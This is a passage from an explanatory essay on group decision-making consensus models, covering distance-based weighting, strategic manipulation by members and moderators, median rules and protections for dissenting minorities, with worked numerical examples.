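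*Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) also uses average similarity to estimate workers' competence, even when each worker labels only some of the items. Truth-discovery methods can also include questions with verified answers. A committee could similarly score its members on past forecasts, which would reveal a bias that the whole group shares.

Evidence from votes does not transfer directly to averages. Cheung and Ngai (1996), in *Consensus Decision Process*, found that small changes from equal weights do not make a majority vote more accurate, because they rarely change who wins. In a committee of five with one vote each, reducing one member's weight to any value above zero changes no outcome, because any three members still outweigh the other two. When ratings are averaged, any such reduction changes the result unless that member's rating equals the average.

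### Finding a correct minority

Giving more weight to confident members does little to protect dissenters when they are right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested a version of this weighting with a perceptual task. He paired participants only for the analysis and took the more confident one's answer on each trial. This usually beat the better individual in the pair, but it did worse when most participants were wrong, because confidence followed how common an answer was rather than whether it was correct.

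In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another approach, which asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their method chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted. Kurvers and colleagues mention it as a possible way to solve wicked cases.

A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose seven people in ten say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and three know that the capital is Harrisburg. The seven expect 90% of people to say yes. The three realise that many people will make this mistake, and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is that 13% will say no, but 30% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins with only three votes.

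The method works because the informed minority knows something about the majority's mistake that the majority does not. It can fail if the majority underestimates how many people believe something false. If 5% believe a rumour and predict that 20% do, while everyone else predicts 2%, the average prediction is 2.9%. The rumour's actual support is higher than that, so it too counts as surprisingly popular. Still, asking for predictions gives the group information that distance cannot provide.

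### Questions without a correct answer

All these arguments assume that there is a correct answer, z. If members disagree because they want different things, there is no z, so distance can't be a sign of error. Suppose the members of group B are residents rating a new road, and the three at 0.8 are the only ones who would use it. Their ratings may describe their interests perfectly, even though the other seven have different interests.

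Klein and Sprenger limit their own model by writing that a task can be a matter of judgement with no factual component, and that weights may then depend on how central a member's opinion is. That may describe how groups behave, but it does not make the central opinion more correct.

Many decisions involve disagreement about both facts and priorities. In the Jaén example, members of the commission could disagree about how likely fossil fuel exploration was to pollute groundwater and about how much pollution would be acceptable in return for jobs. A single rating mixes the two. If members rated them separately, a group could weight only the factual estimates by past accuracy. Stephen Miran's dissent at the Federal Reserve is just as ambiguous, since a preference for lower rates can come from a different economic forecast, different priorities or political loyalty.

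### Penalties on extreme statements

Distance might also be a sign of dishonesty, even where there is no correct answer. If a group takes the plain mean, a member who wants a result of 0.6 can often bring the mean closer to 0.6 by reporting 1.0. An extreme report is therefore some evidence of exaggeration.

Yager (2001), in *Penalizing strategic preference manipulation in multi-agent decision making*, studied groups in which each member scores the options and a formula combines the scores. He suggested changing the formula to discourage members from misreporting their scores to get their favourite chosen. According to Quesada and colleagues, the penalty in Yager's early proposals depends on how drastic and biased a member's opinions are, and it applies before the group selects an option.

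A simple penalty of this kind, invented here for illustration, halves the weight of anyone who gives one option 1 and another 0. Three members score options a and b. Members 2 and 3 honestly report 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.6 and 0.7. Member 1's honest scores are 0.9 and 0.7:

| Member 1's report for a and b | Total for a | Total for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 (honest) | 2.00 | 2.20 | b |
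| 1 and 0, without a penalty | 2.10 | 1.50 | a |
| 1 and 0, at half weight | 1.60 | 1.50 | a |
| 0.95 and 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.00 | a |

Halving the weight would not stop the manipulation, but cutting it to a quarter would. However, member 1 can win without an extreme report, and without any penalty, by lowering the score for b from 0.7 to 0.5 and slightly raising the score for a. A member who honestly considers a perfect and b worthless would lose influence, because the penalty depends on the reported scores, and an honest report can contain the same scores as an exaggerated one.

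### What a manipulator should report

Penalties based on distance have the same problem. Under the exponential rule, a member's pull (weight times distance) is greatest at a distance of 1/θ, so a manipulator gains the most pull by reporting an opinion at that moderate distance.

Suppose the other four members of group A report 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the group measures distance from the median of 0.5 with θ = 5. The fifth member's report then has these effects:

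| Fifth member's report | Plain mean | Exponential weights | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 0.72 | 0.544 | 0.521 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.5 |

The exponential rule limits how far a manipulator can move the result. A manipulator can raise the plain mean from 0.5 to 0.6, but the weighted result only to 0.521. This gives the rule an advantage over the mean for a group that expects crude exaggeration.

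However, the rule still rewards members for understating or exaggerating their support. A member who favours 1.0 moves the result by 0.012 if they report 1.0 and by 0.021 if they report 0.72. A member who favours 0.6 also does best to report 0.72. The same is true of anyone who wants a result of 0.521 or higher, so the group can no longer tell mild supporters from enthusiastic ones.

Penalizing distance also makes distance a weaker sign of manipulation. Under the plain mean, a report of 1.0 might well be an exaggeration. Under exponential weights, manipulators who know the formula have no reason to report 1.0. Members who still report it are more likely to be sincere or unfamiliar with the formula, yet they lose the most weight.

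To choose the best report, a manipulator needs to know roughly where the reference point is and how fast weight falls with distance from it. The first round of a consensus-reaching process often reveals the reference point, because the moderator tells members which way to move. A cut-off makes the choice even simpler. If opinions up to 0.3 from the median get full weight, the best report is 0.8, which raises the collective opinion to 0.56.

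Penalties for refusing advice create another opportunity for manipulation. Members who favour 0.8 can open at 1.0 and then move to 0.8 when the moderator asks them to compromise. They appear cooperative without giving anything up, while a member who opens honestly at 0.8 has to make a real concession to get the same credit.

### Coalitions and the reference point

Several manipulators can also work together to move the reference point. Suppose ten jurors are setting damages, and seven want $300,000 while three want $800,000. Each juror's weight falls by 63% for every $100,000 between their figure and the mean. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is $450,000 and the weighted result is about $327,000.

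Now one of the three asks for $4.3 million instead. This raises the mean to $800,000, the amount the other two are asking for. Those two keep their full weight, while the seven, who are $500,000 from the mean, keep less than 1% of theirs. The juror who named the absurd figure has practically no weight, but the figure has already worked as a decoy by shifting the mean. The result is about $788,000, and repeating the calculation from there barely changes it.

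| | Honest reports | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $450,000 | $800,000 |
| Weighted by distance from the mean | $327,000 | $788,000 |
| Median | $300,000 | $300,000 |

All three benefit, so the coalition needs no bribes or threats. The formula removes almost all of the decoy's direct influence on the result but leaves its influence on the reference point. Measuring distance from the median would prevent this attack, because the median stays at $300,000.

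### Why nobody gains by misreporting to a median

The median also protects against individual manipulation when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each member has one favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it on either side. Hervé Moulin analysed voting rules for such preferences in 1980.

In group A, the member at 1.0 would like a result above the median of 0.5, but no report from them can raise it. The member at 0.4 would like a lower result, but reporting 0 changes nothing either. Members can move the median only by reporting a figure on the other side of it, which moves it away from what they want. A member whose favourite is the median already has the best possible result. For the same reasons, no coalition can misreport in a way that makes all its members better off.

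Moulin also proved that if a rule uses only the members' reported favourites, treats all members alike and never lets a member gain by misreporting, it must be a median, though the group may add fixed figures to the reports before taking it. For example, adding four zeros to group A's five ratings makes the lowest rating, 0.4, the result. An average with weights that fall with distance is not a rule of this type, so changing its decay rate can reduce the gain from manipulation but cannot remove the incentive altogether.

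The guarantee requires single-peaked preferences, which people may not have. For example, someone may want a new bridge built properly or not at all, and like a half-funded bridge least. The guarantee also applies only to a single number, while many consensus models collect whole tables of comparisons. And if everybody is honest and equally accurate, with normal errors, the median of five opinions is less accurate than the mean, with a typical error of 0.054 against 0.045. The choice between the two therefore depends partly on whether a group is more worried about random error or about manipulation.

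### Who sets the weights

Like group members, whoever sets the weights can manipulate a weighted average. In *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, Dong, Liu and colleagues study a decision maker who chooses the weights to get a desired ranking without changing the evaluations. These weights apply to criteria, such as price and quality, rather than to group members, but both kinds are weights in an average.

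In their smallest example, three options have fixed scores on four criteria, and each option comes first under some set of weights. They also ranked 50 universities on six criteria, including prizes, publications and highly cited researchers. Depending on the weights, one university could come anywhere from 1st to 47th.

They compared this with *ordered weighted averaging*, which attaches weights to positions instead of criteria, so one weight applies to a university's highest score, another to its second highest, and so on. The same university could then rank only between 1st and 10th. In simulations with random scores, this method also gave a much narrower range of possible rankings on average. The median is also an ordered weighted average, with all the weight on the middle position.

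*Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) extends the problem to groups. Each member gives a range for every criterion's weight, and the group uses the average of the members' weights. The manipulator has to persuade members to leave their ranges, at a cost proportional to how far outside them they move. For example, if a member accepts weights from 0.2 to 0.3 and the manipulator needs 0.4, the cost is 0.1 times that member's price. Any ranking the manipulator can reach within the original ranges is free, so wider ranges make manipulation cheaper.

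In a model that weights members by distance, whoever chooses the reference point and the decay rate can also influence the outcome. Suppose group B's proposal needs a collective opinion of at least 0.4 to pass, and the moderator applies the exponential rule once, measuring distance from the mean. With a decay rate of θ = 2, the collective opinion is 0.41 and the proposal passes, but with θ = 3 it is 0.395 and the proposal fails. A moderator who sees the ratings before choosing θ can therefore decide the outcome without changing anybody's evaluation.

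## What minorities lose and how models protect them

When the moderator of group B raises the decay rate from 2 to 3 and the proposal fails, the three members at 0.8 lose a decision they would otherwise have won. Whether this is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and at least four standards are relevant.

### Four standards of fairness

*Equal treatment* means that a member's weight does not depend on their opinion. Distance weighting meets a weak version of this standard, because it applies the same formula to everyone and two members who swapped evaluations would also swap weights. It fails the full standard, because a member who changes their opinion can change their weight. With θ = 5 and distances measured from the mean, each of the three dissenters in group B has 4.5% of the influence. If one of them changed their rating to 0.3, their share would rise to 11.8%.

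*Proportional influence* means that a bloc's share of the influence equals its share of the members. A rule can treat everyone equally and still fail this test. The median does, since group B's median would be 0.3 even if the three had all rated the proposal at 1.0. The plain mean passes. Exponential weights fail, and the smallest blocs lose the most. The table assumes ten members, some at 0.8 and the rest at 0.3, with θ = 5 and a single pass from the mean:

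| Members at 0.8 | Proportional share | Share with exponential weights | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 20% | 5.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 30% | 13.6% | 55% |
| 4 | 40% | 28.8% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

*Minimum influence* means that nobody's share of the total weight falls below a set floor. Exponential weights never reach zero, but for a lone dissenter, a 1.5% share might be little different from none. Cut-offs and expulsion fail this test because they reduce a dissenter's share to zero.

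The fourth standard is a *fair hearing*, which means that members can explain their views and the others consider them before the group decides. Asa, Kato and Mine (2022), in *Composite Consensus-Building Process*, trace this idea to social psychology. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker showed that free discussion can make participants more satisfied with an outcome and more likely to find it fair. Gerald Leventhal described the features of a procedure that have this effect. A weighting formula doesn't provide a hearing or rule one out, but if it starts reducing the weight of distant opinions in the first round, dissenters lose influence before they have given their reasons.

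### What an agreement to seek consensus justifies

One argument for reducing a dissenter's weight is that members accepted the goal of consensus when they joined, and a single holdout should not block everyone else. Shi and colleagues give the example of a company board that has to choose one of three market strategies by the end of the day. The chairman asks the directors to balance voicing their opinions against reaching agreement. If one director cares only about their own opinion and holds up the decision, the board gives that opinion less consideration.

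This is a good answer to the complaint about equal treatment, provided the directors knew both the aim and the formula before they knew whom the formula would affect. They could also have agreed to give up proportional influence, but they agreed to a penalty for obstruction. Nobody has refused anything yet in the first round, so the agreement does not justify reducing weights for initial distance.

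Consent to compromise is harder to assume in another of Shi and colleagues' examples, a series of public hearings on where to put a waste disposal site. Officials, specialists and local residents take part, and anyone who helps the group towards agreement is given more weight. Residents beside one of the three possible sites have the strongest reasons to hold out, and may never have agreed to compromise.

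The reply also does not justify reducing a member's influence to zero. A holdout can block a decision only because the group requires a consensus threshold to be met first. If the board took a majority vote or a plain average when time ran out, the director could no longer block the decision, but their opinion would still count.

A promise to seek consensus binds the majority too, so it strengthens the minority's claim to a fair hearing. What the members understood by consensus also matters. Asa and colleagues follow the anthropologist David Graeber, for whom consensus is a compromise that nobody objects to strongly enough to refuse. If a group promised its members this kind of consensus, reducing the weight of those who refuse does not keep the promise.

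### Influence against agreement

Mixing equal weights with exponential ones shows how much measured agreement a group gives up by protecting a minority. Let m be the proportion of equal weight in the mix. With θ = 5, the joint share of the three dissenters in group B is

s = 0.30m + 0.136(1 − m)

and as long as nobody moves, the consensus degree κ₁ is 1 − s(1 − s), as before. The last column shows how much closer the two blocs would have to come, at the same influence shares, for κ₁ to reach 0.85:

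| Equal weight in the mix | Minority's share | Collective opinion | κ₁ | Movement still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0.450 | 0.79 | 0.143 |
| 75% | 26% | 0.430 | 0.81 | 0.109 |
| 50% | 22% | 0.409 | 0.83 | 0.060 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.389 | 0.85 | none |
| 0% | 14% | 0.368 | 0.88 | none |

The largest share that the minority can keep without any movement follows from setting 1 − s(1 − s) equal to 0.85:

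s = (1 − √(1 − 4 × 0.15)) / 2 = 0.184

At a threshold of 0.85, the three can therefore have at most 18.4% of the influence, so equal weighting can make up no more than 29% of the mix. (The equation's other solution gives the three 81.6%, which would leave the seven with the minority of the influence.) This group cannot reach the threshold with proportional influence unless somebody changes their evaluation.

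Raising the threshold makes this worse if reduced weights also count in the consensus degree. A threshold of 0.80 then leaves room for a share of 27.6%, and one of 0.90 for only 11.3%. A minority might expect a higher threshold to protect it instead, since the group has to win over more of its members before deciding.

Dissenters can refuse to change their opinions if the arguments do not persuade them, but a model can lower their weight, and so their influence, without their consent.

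### Letting a minority argue for more weight

A small bloc may be far from the group because it is obstructive or because it knows something the others don't. Xu, Du and Chen (2015), in *Consensus model for multi-criteria large-group emergency decision making considering non-cooperative behaviors*, treat minority opinions and non-cooperation as separate problems. According to Shi and colleagues, Xu, Du and Chen stressed that minority opinions matter to the process but are easy to overlook because they carry little weight. To identify non-cooperation, they compare how far a bloc offers to move with a figure calculated from the evaluations, as a check on the offer, which may reflect pressure from inside or outside the group. Blocs that offer less than this figure lose weight in steps.

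*Consensus Model Handling Minority Opinions and Noncooperative Behaviors in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making* (Gou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach further. Gou's doctoral thesis, *Double hierarchy linguistic preference information* (2019), contains an earlier version with a worked example. The thesis argues that the 2015 model leaves too much of the clustering to human judgement and loses information when it rescales the evaluations.

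In the example, 20 experts must identify the main cause of haze in a Chinese city. They compare four possible causes in phrases such as "only a little good", which the model converts into numbers. A clustering method then sorts the experts into five clusters, each weighted by its share of the 20 experts. The consensus threshold is 0.85.

In each round, the model selects the cluster furthest from the collective opinion. If the cluster is small, it counts as a minority, and its experts explain their view to the other clusters. In the example, clusters of two and four experts counted as minorities, but one of five did not. If more than half of the other clusters find the view worth considering, the model increases the minority's weight, with a larger increase for more support.

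In round one, the minority was a cluster of two experts with a weight of 0.10. All four other clusters supported it, two more than half. The model lists the clusters' weights in ascending order and moves the minority up by that surplus, here two places. The list was 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, so the minority's weight became 0.20, or 18.2% of the new total. Each of its two experts then had about twice as much influence as any other expert, well above a proportional share.

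Nobody changed their opinion, but this protection slightly raised the overall consensus degree, from 0.784 to 0.785, by shifting the collective opinion towards the minority. The overall degree is an unweighted average of the five clusters' degrees, so a cluster's disagreement counts just as much after the cluster loses weight.

Dissenters fared worse in the later rounds. In round two, the furthest cluster had five experts, too many to count as a minority, so the model tested it for non-cooperation instead. The other clusters suggested that it move between 43% and 65% of the way to the collective opinion. It offered to move 80% of the way and kept its full weight. Its move raised the overall consensus degree to 0.823.

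In round three, a cluster of four counted as a minority, but only one other cluster supported its view, so it got no extra weight and faced the same test. It offered to move 85% of the way. Because another cluster had asked for 90%, the model classed the minority cluster as partly non-cooperative and cut its share from 18.2% to 15.1%. The overall degree of consensus then reached 0.857, and the process ended.

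The size of that shortfall depends on the range of acceptable offers, whose lower end was calculated as 0.67. The model's formula appears to give 0.32 instead, which would have made the shortfall too small for a penalty.

The model treats a cluster as completely non-cooperative if its offer does not exceed the lowest figure in the range, and removes it from the group to save time. The same model can therefore double a minority's weight or expel it, depending largely on the other clusters. They judge whether the minority's view deserves attention and help set how far it should move. A minority gains weight if it persuades most of the other clusters, so the added weight goes to the minorities that need protection least.

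Gou also says that the group should pay close attention to dissent from leaders and experienced experts, but be cautious about dissent from young, aggressive or unusually independent members. This departs from equal treatment in a new way, because how seriously the group takes dissenters depends on their status.

Reliance on fossil fuels came out as the main cause of the haze in the final ranking. An earlier model by Gou and co-authors, which does not handle minorities separately, gave a similar result. The example therefore shows how a minority can gain weight, but provides no evidence that the extra weight improved or even changed the decision.

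### Members who move further than asked

In most consensus models, the most a member can do to cooperate is accept the moderator's advice in full. Jiang (2023), in *Non-Cooperative Behavior Management in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making*, lets members go further than the advice to make up for another member's refusal. Jiang calls this *altruistic behaviour* and expects it from members who strongly trust the person who refuses.

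In group B with equal weights, κ₁ reaches 0.85 if all three dissenters move to 0.66. If one of them stays at 0.80, the other two can still bring κ₁ to 0.85 by moving to 0.59, but each then moves 50% farther. The collective opinion is 0.407 and the total movement is 0.43 in both cases.

Jiang distinguishes three kinds of non-cooperation: refusing advice or moving the wrong way, giving random answers to hide one's intentions, and deliberately exaggerating or understating a score. Altruistic members can compensate for all three. This seems generous to members who exaggerate, though the model still reduces the weights of non-cooperative members.

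The protection also depends on personal connections. The model sets trust between two people at 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they have no direct or indirect relationship. A well-connected member who refuses to move may therefore have several people willing to move on their behalf, while a newcomer with an unpopular opinion may have none.

### Paying members to move

Another approach leaves the weights alone and treats each member's movement as a cost. Minimum cost consensus, which David Ben-Arieh and Todd Easton introduced in 2007, works this way. If o_k is member k's original evaluation, x_k the revised one, c_k the cost of moving that member by one unit and g the collective opinion after the changes, the problem is to minimise

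Σ c_k |x_k − o_k|, subject to |x_k − g| ≤ ε for every member

The cost can be a payment, the time it takes to persuade someone, or a measure of how much the member minds.

Suppose two members rate a proposal at 0.2 and 0.8, g is their mean, and ε is 0.1. They can then be at most 0.2 apart, so they have to close a gap of 0.4 between them:

| Who moves | Revised evaluations | Collective opinion | Cost if both charge 1 per unit | Cost if the second charges 3 |
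|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member only | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both equally | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second member only | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

When members charge equal prices, the three solutions cost the same, so the criterion does not distinguish between collective opinions as different as 0.3 and 0.7. If the second member charges three times as much as the first, the cheapest solution is for only the first member to move. This gives members a reason to overstate their price and favours those who can afford to turn down a payment.

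In a larger group, the cheapest solution tends to move the minority simply because it has fewer members. All four of these ways to bring group B to a κ₁ of 0.85 keep the weights equal:

| Who moves | The seven end at | The three end at | Collective opinion | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three | 0.300 | 0.657 | 0.407 | 0.43 |
| Everyone, by 29% of their distance from the mean | 0.343 | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.60 |
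| Everyone, by the same amount | 0.371 | 0.729 | 0.479 | 0.71 |
| Only the seven | 0.443 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 1.00 |

The option with the least total movement leaves the collective opinion at 0.407, close to the 0.392 that would have resulted from cutting the minority's share to 18.4%. Keeping everyone's weight equal therefore does little for a minority if the group then minimises total movement. The main differences are that the three may receive compensation and can refuse the change if their consent is required.

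### Sharing the movement fairly

Some versions add a condition on who bears the cost. *Consensus methods with Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining game*, a 2024 journal article by Shen, Ma and colleagues, treats dividing the cost as a bargaining problem between subgroups. Each subgroup has a *threat point*, the cost it would bear without cooperating, and an *ideal point*, the lowest cost it could hope for if it cooperates.

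The *Nash solution* picks the division that maximises the product of the subgroups' savings relative to their threat points. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each subgroup the same fraction of its largest possible saving. Suppose two subgroups would bear costs of 0.5 and 0.1 on their own, but a total of 0.4 if they cooperate, a saving of 0.2. The first could save at most 0.2, and the second at most 0.1, because its cost cannot fall below zero.

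| | First subgroup pays | Second subgroup pays |
|---|---|---|
| Without cooperation | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Nash | 0.400 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.367 | 0.033 |

Both methods divide the gains from cooperation fairly, but they take the threat points as given. A subgroup that would have to change its opinions a lot without cooperation starts with a high threat point, so it still bears most of the cost. Shen and colleagues also found that subgroups can sometimes reach consensus at a lower cost without cooperating, in which case there is no gain to divide.

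Asa and colleagues aim for equal sacrifice instead. They start from an older method in which each participant ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. If no option is acceptable to everyone, the method chooses the one that requires the fewest extra concessions in total. In their example, three participants rank options a, b and c:

| Participant | Ranking | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
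| 1 | a, b, c | a and b |
| 2 | b, c, a | b |
| 3 | c, a, b | c and a |

Option b wins because it needs only one concession, while option c would need two, one each from participants 1 and 2. Participant 3 makes the concession for option b and ends up with their last choice.

Asa and colleagues propose instead to search all possible rankings for the one that requires the most equal number of changes from each participant. Suppose seven members rank the options a, b, c and three rank them c, b, a. If we count swaps between neighbouring options, the majority's ranking requires no swaps from the seven and three from each of the others. The ranking b, a, c requires one swap from each of the seven and two from each of the three. This is much more equal and puts the compromise option first, but it takes 13 swaps in total instead of 9. Most members would lose their first choice for the sake of three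 people, which they may consider unfair too.

### Measuring the largest disagreement

García-Zamora, Dutta and Martinez (2025), in *Mutual Consensus and its Application in Minimum Cost Consensus Models*, measure agreement by the largest gap between any two members, so that an average cannot hide a few sharp disagreements:

κ(x) = max |x_i − x_j|

Here a lower value means more agreement, and Group B has a value of 0.5. The formula has no weights, so penalising the dissenters cannot improve this value. Agreement among the seven cannot make up for their distance from the three either.

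The corresponding minimum cost model finds the changes with the lowest total cost that leave no two members more than δ apart. In a group of 50, this means limiting the gap between each of 1,225 pairs. García-Zamora and colleagues prove that it is enough to sort the members by evaluation, keep them in that order and limit the gap between the highest and the lowest. They also prove that any member whose evaluation changes ends up at one end of the final range.

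Meeting this limit also guarantees agreement by the older measures. The collective opinion lies between the lowest and highest evaluations, so if these are at most δ apart, nobody is further than δ from the collective opinion. A weighted average of these distances therefore cannot exceed δ, whatever the weights. With a limit of 0.15, κ₁ and κ₂ are both at least 0.85.

This prevents a group from declaring consensus while ignoring a minority, but the minority may still have to move. At equal prices, the cheapest way to meet a limit of 0.15 in group B is to move all three dissenters from 0.80 to 0.45. Each moves by 0.35, compared with 0.14 when the group only needs a κ₁ of 0.85. The majority would move instead only if the dissenters' price per unit were more than 7/3 times the majority's.

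If members are free to refuse, the strict limit also gives each of them a veto. A single person at 1.0 can block consensus among a thousand others, which penalties for holdouts were meant to prevent.

### Whether dissent improves decisions

The majority also loses if a group discourages dissent. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, exposure to a minority view led people to think about a problem in more ways. Nemeth and Julianne Kwan (1987) asked participants to find words in strings of letters after telling them how others had done it. Participants who believed that a minority had read the letters backwards went on to try several strategies and found more words, while those who believed that a majority had done so tended to copy the majority. In a later experiment by Nemeth and her colleagues, a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas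 than one who had been asked to play devil's advocate.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied dissent in real discussions by asking 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so a group could see which candidate was best only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with disagreement found the best candidate significantly more often, even when no member initially favoured that candidate, and more often still when one did. Disagreement helped mainly because it led to more intensive discussion.

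This is good evidence that dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. But the task had a correct answer and was designed so that members could find it by sharing information. Groups that disagree about priorities, or whose members all have the same information, may benefit less. The experiments also did not reduce the weight of anyone's opinion. If the benefit comes from the discussion, a group could in principle hear the dissenters out, let everyone revise their opinions and only then apply distance weights. But members who know about the formula may keep unusual opinions to themselves from the start.

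Organisers can also remove dissent before a meeting begins. Esade's *How to improve decision-making in groups* describes research by Núria Agell and colleagues on profiles that record how precise and how dissenting an expert's past assessments were. Organisers can use these profiles to pick people close to the average if they want easy agreement, or firm dissenters if they want a vigorous argument. A panel chosen for closeness would have a high consensus degree with equal weights, and would contain no minority for a formula to protect.

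### Design choices and their costs

A *weight floor* is the most direct way to guarantee minimum influence. In group B, a floor of 5% per member, which is half an equal share, raises the three dissenters' joint share only from 13.6% to 15%, and κ₁ is still 0.87. With any floor above 6.1%, κ₁ cannot reach 0.85 unless a member changes their opinion. The floor also protects members who are careless or dishonest. On a 0–1 scale, one extreme member with a 5% share can shift the collective opinion by up to 0.05.

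*Recoverable weights* let members regain weight after a penalty, which the distance penalty did not allow cooperative members such as e22 to do. The drawback is that members can time their cooperation. Under Quesada and colleagues' rule, a member can refuse all advice for several rounds, comply fully in the last two and finish with full weight.

Shi and colleagues' stricter standard for heavily weighted clusters reduces this risk. In one example, a cluster with 30% of the influence moves towards the group on some ratings and away from it by the same amount on others. The ordinary standard multiplies the cluster's weight by 0.5, and the stricter one multiplies it by 0.42. This protects small clusters from large ones, but two clusters that behave identically can receive different penalties.

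*Penalising conduct instead of position* spares members who start far away but are willing to move. But conduct is hard to measure independently of distance. Shi and colleagues' cooperative index is not fully independent of it, because the index depends on the fraction of its distance from the group's evaluation that a cluster closes. In their example, two clusters each move by 0.10 on one rating. The first started 0.17 from the group's evaluation and closes 59% of the gap, while the second started 0.37 away and closes only 27%. They regard the first move as the greater sacrifice. The second cluster would have to move by 0.22 to get the same credit, so a distant minority has to concede more than a nearby one to count as equally cooperative.

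A conduct penalty is also one-sided in group B, because the moderator's usual rule advises only the three to move, so only they can refuse. Asking all ten members to move by the same amount would test everyone's willingness to compromise, but it requires 0.71 of total movement rather than 0.43. The penalty would still fall on members who refuse because they have good reason to think the others are wrong.

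With an *unweighted agreement measure*, a group can't reach consensus by ignoring the people who disagree. Equal weights in κ₁ don't fully prevent this, as partial penalising showed in group A. If the exponential rule cuts the minority's share to 13.6%, κ₁ with equal weights still rises from 0.79 to 0.82, and it reaches 0.85 if the three minority members have no influence. In both cases, the pairwise measure with equal weights stays at 0.77 and the largest gap at 0.5.

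With such a measure, a group may run out of rounds without reaching consensus, as the simulated Jaén commission did under partial penalising. It then needs another way to decide, such as a majority vote that records dissent, as the Federal Reserve's committee did with Miran's dissent. The minority may still lose, but the result does not present its members as having agreed.
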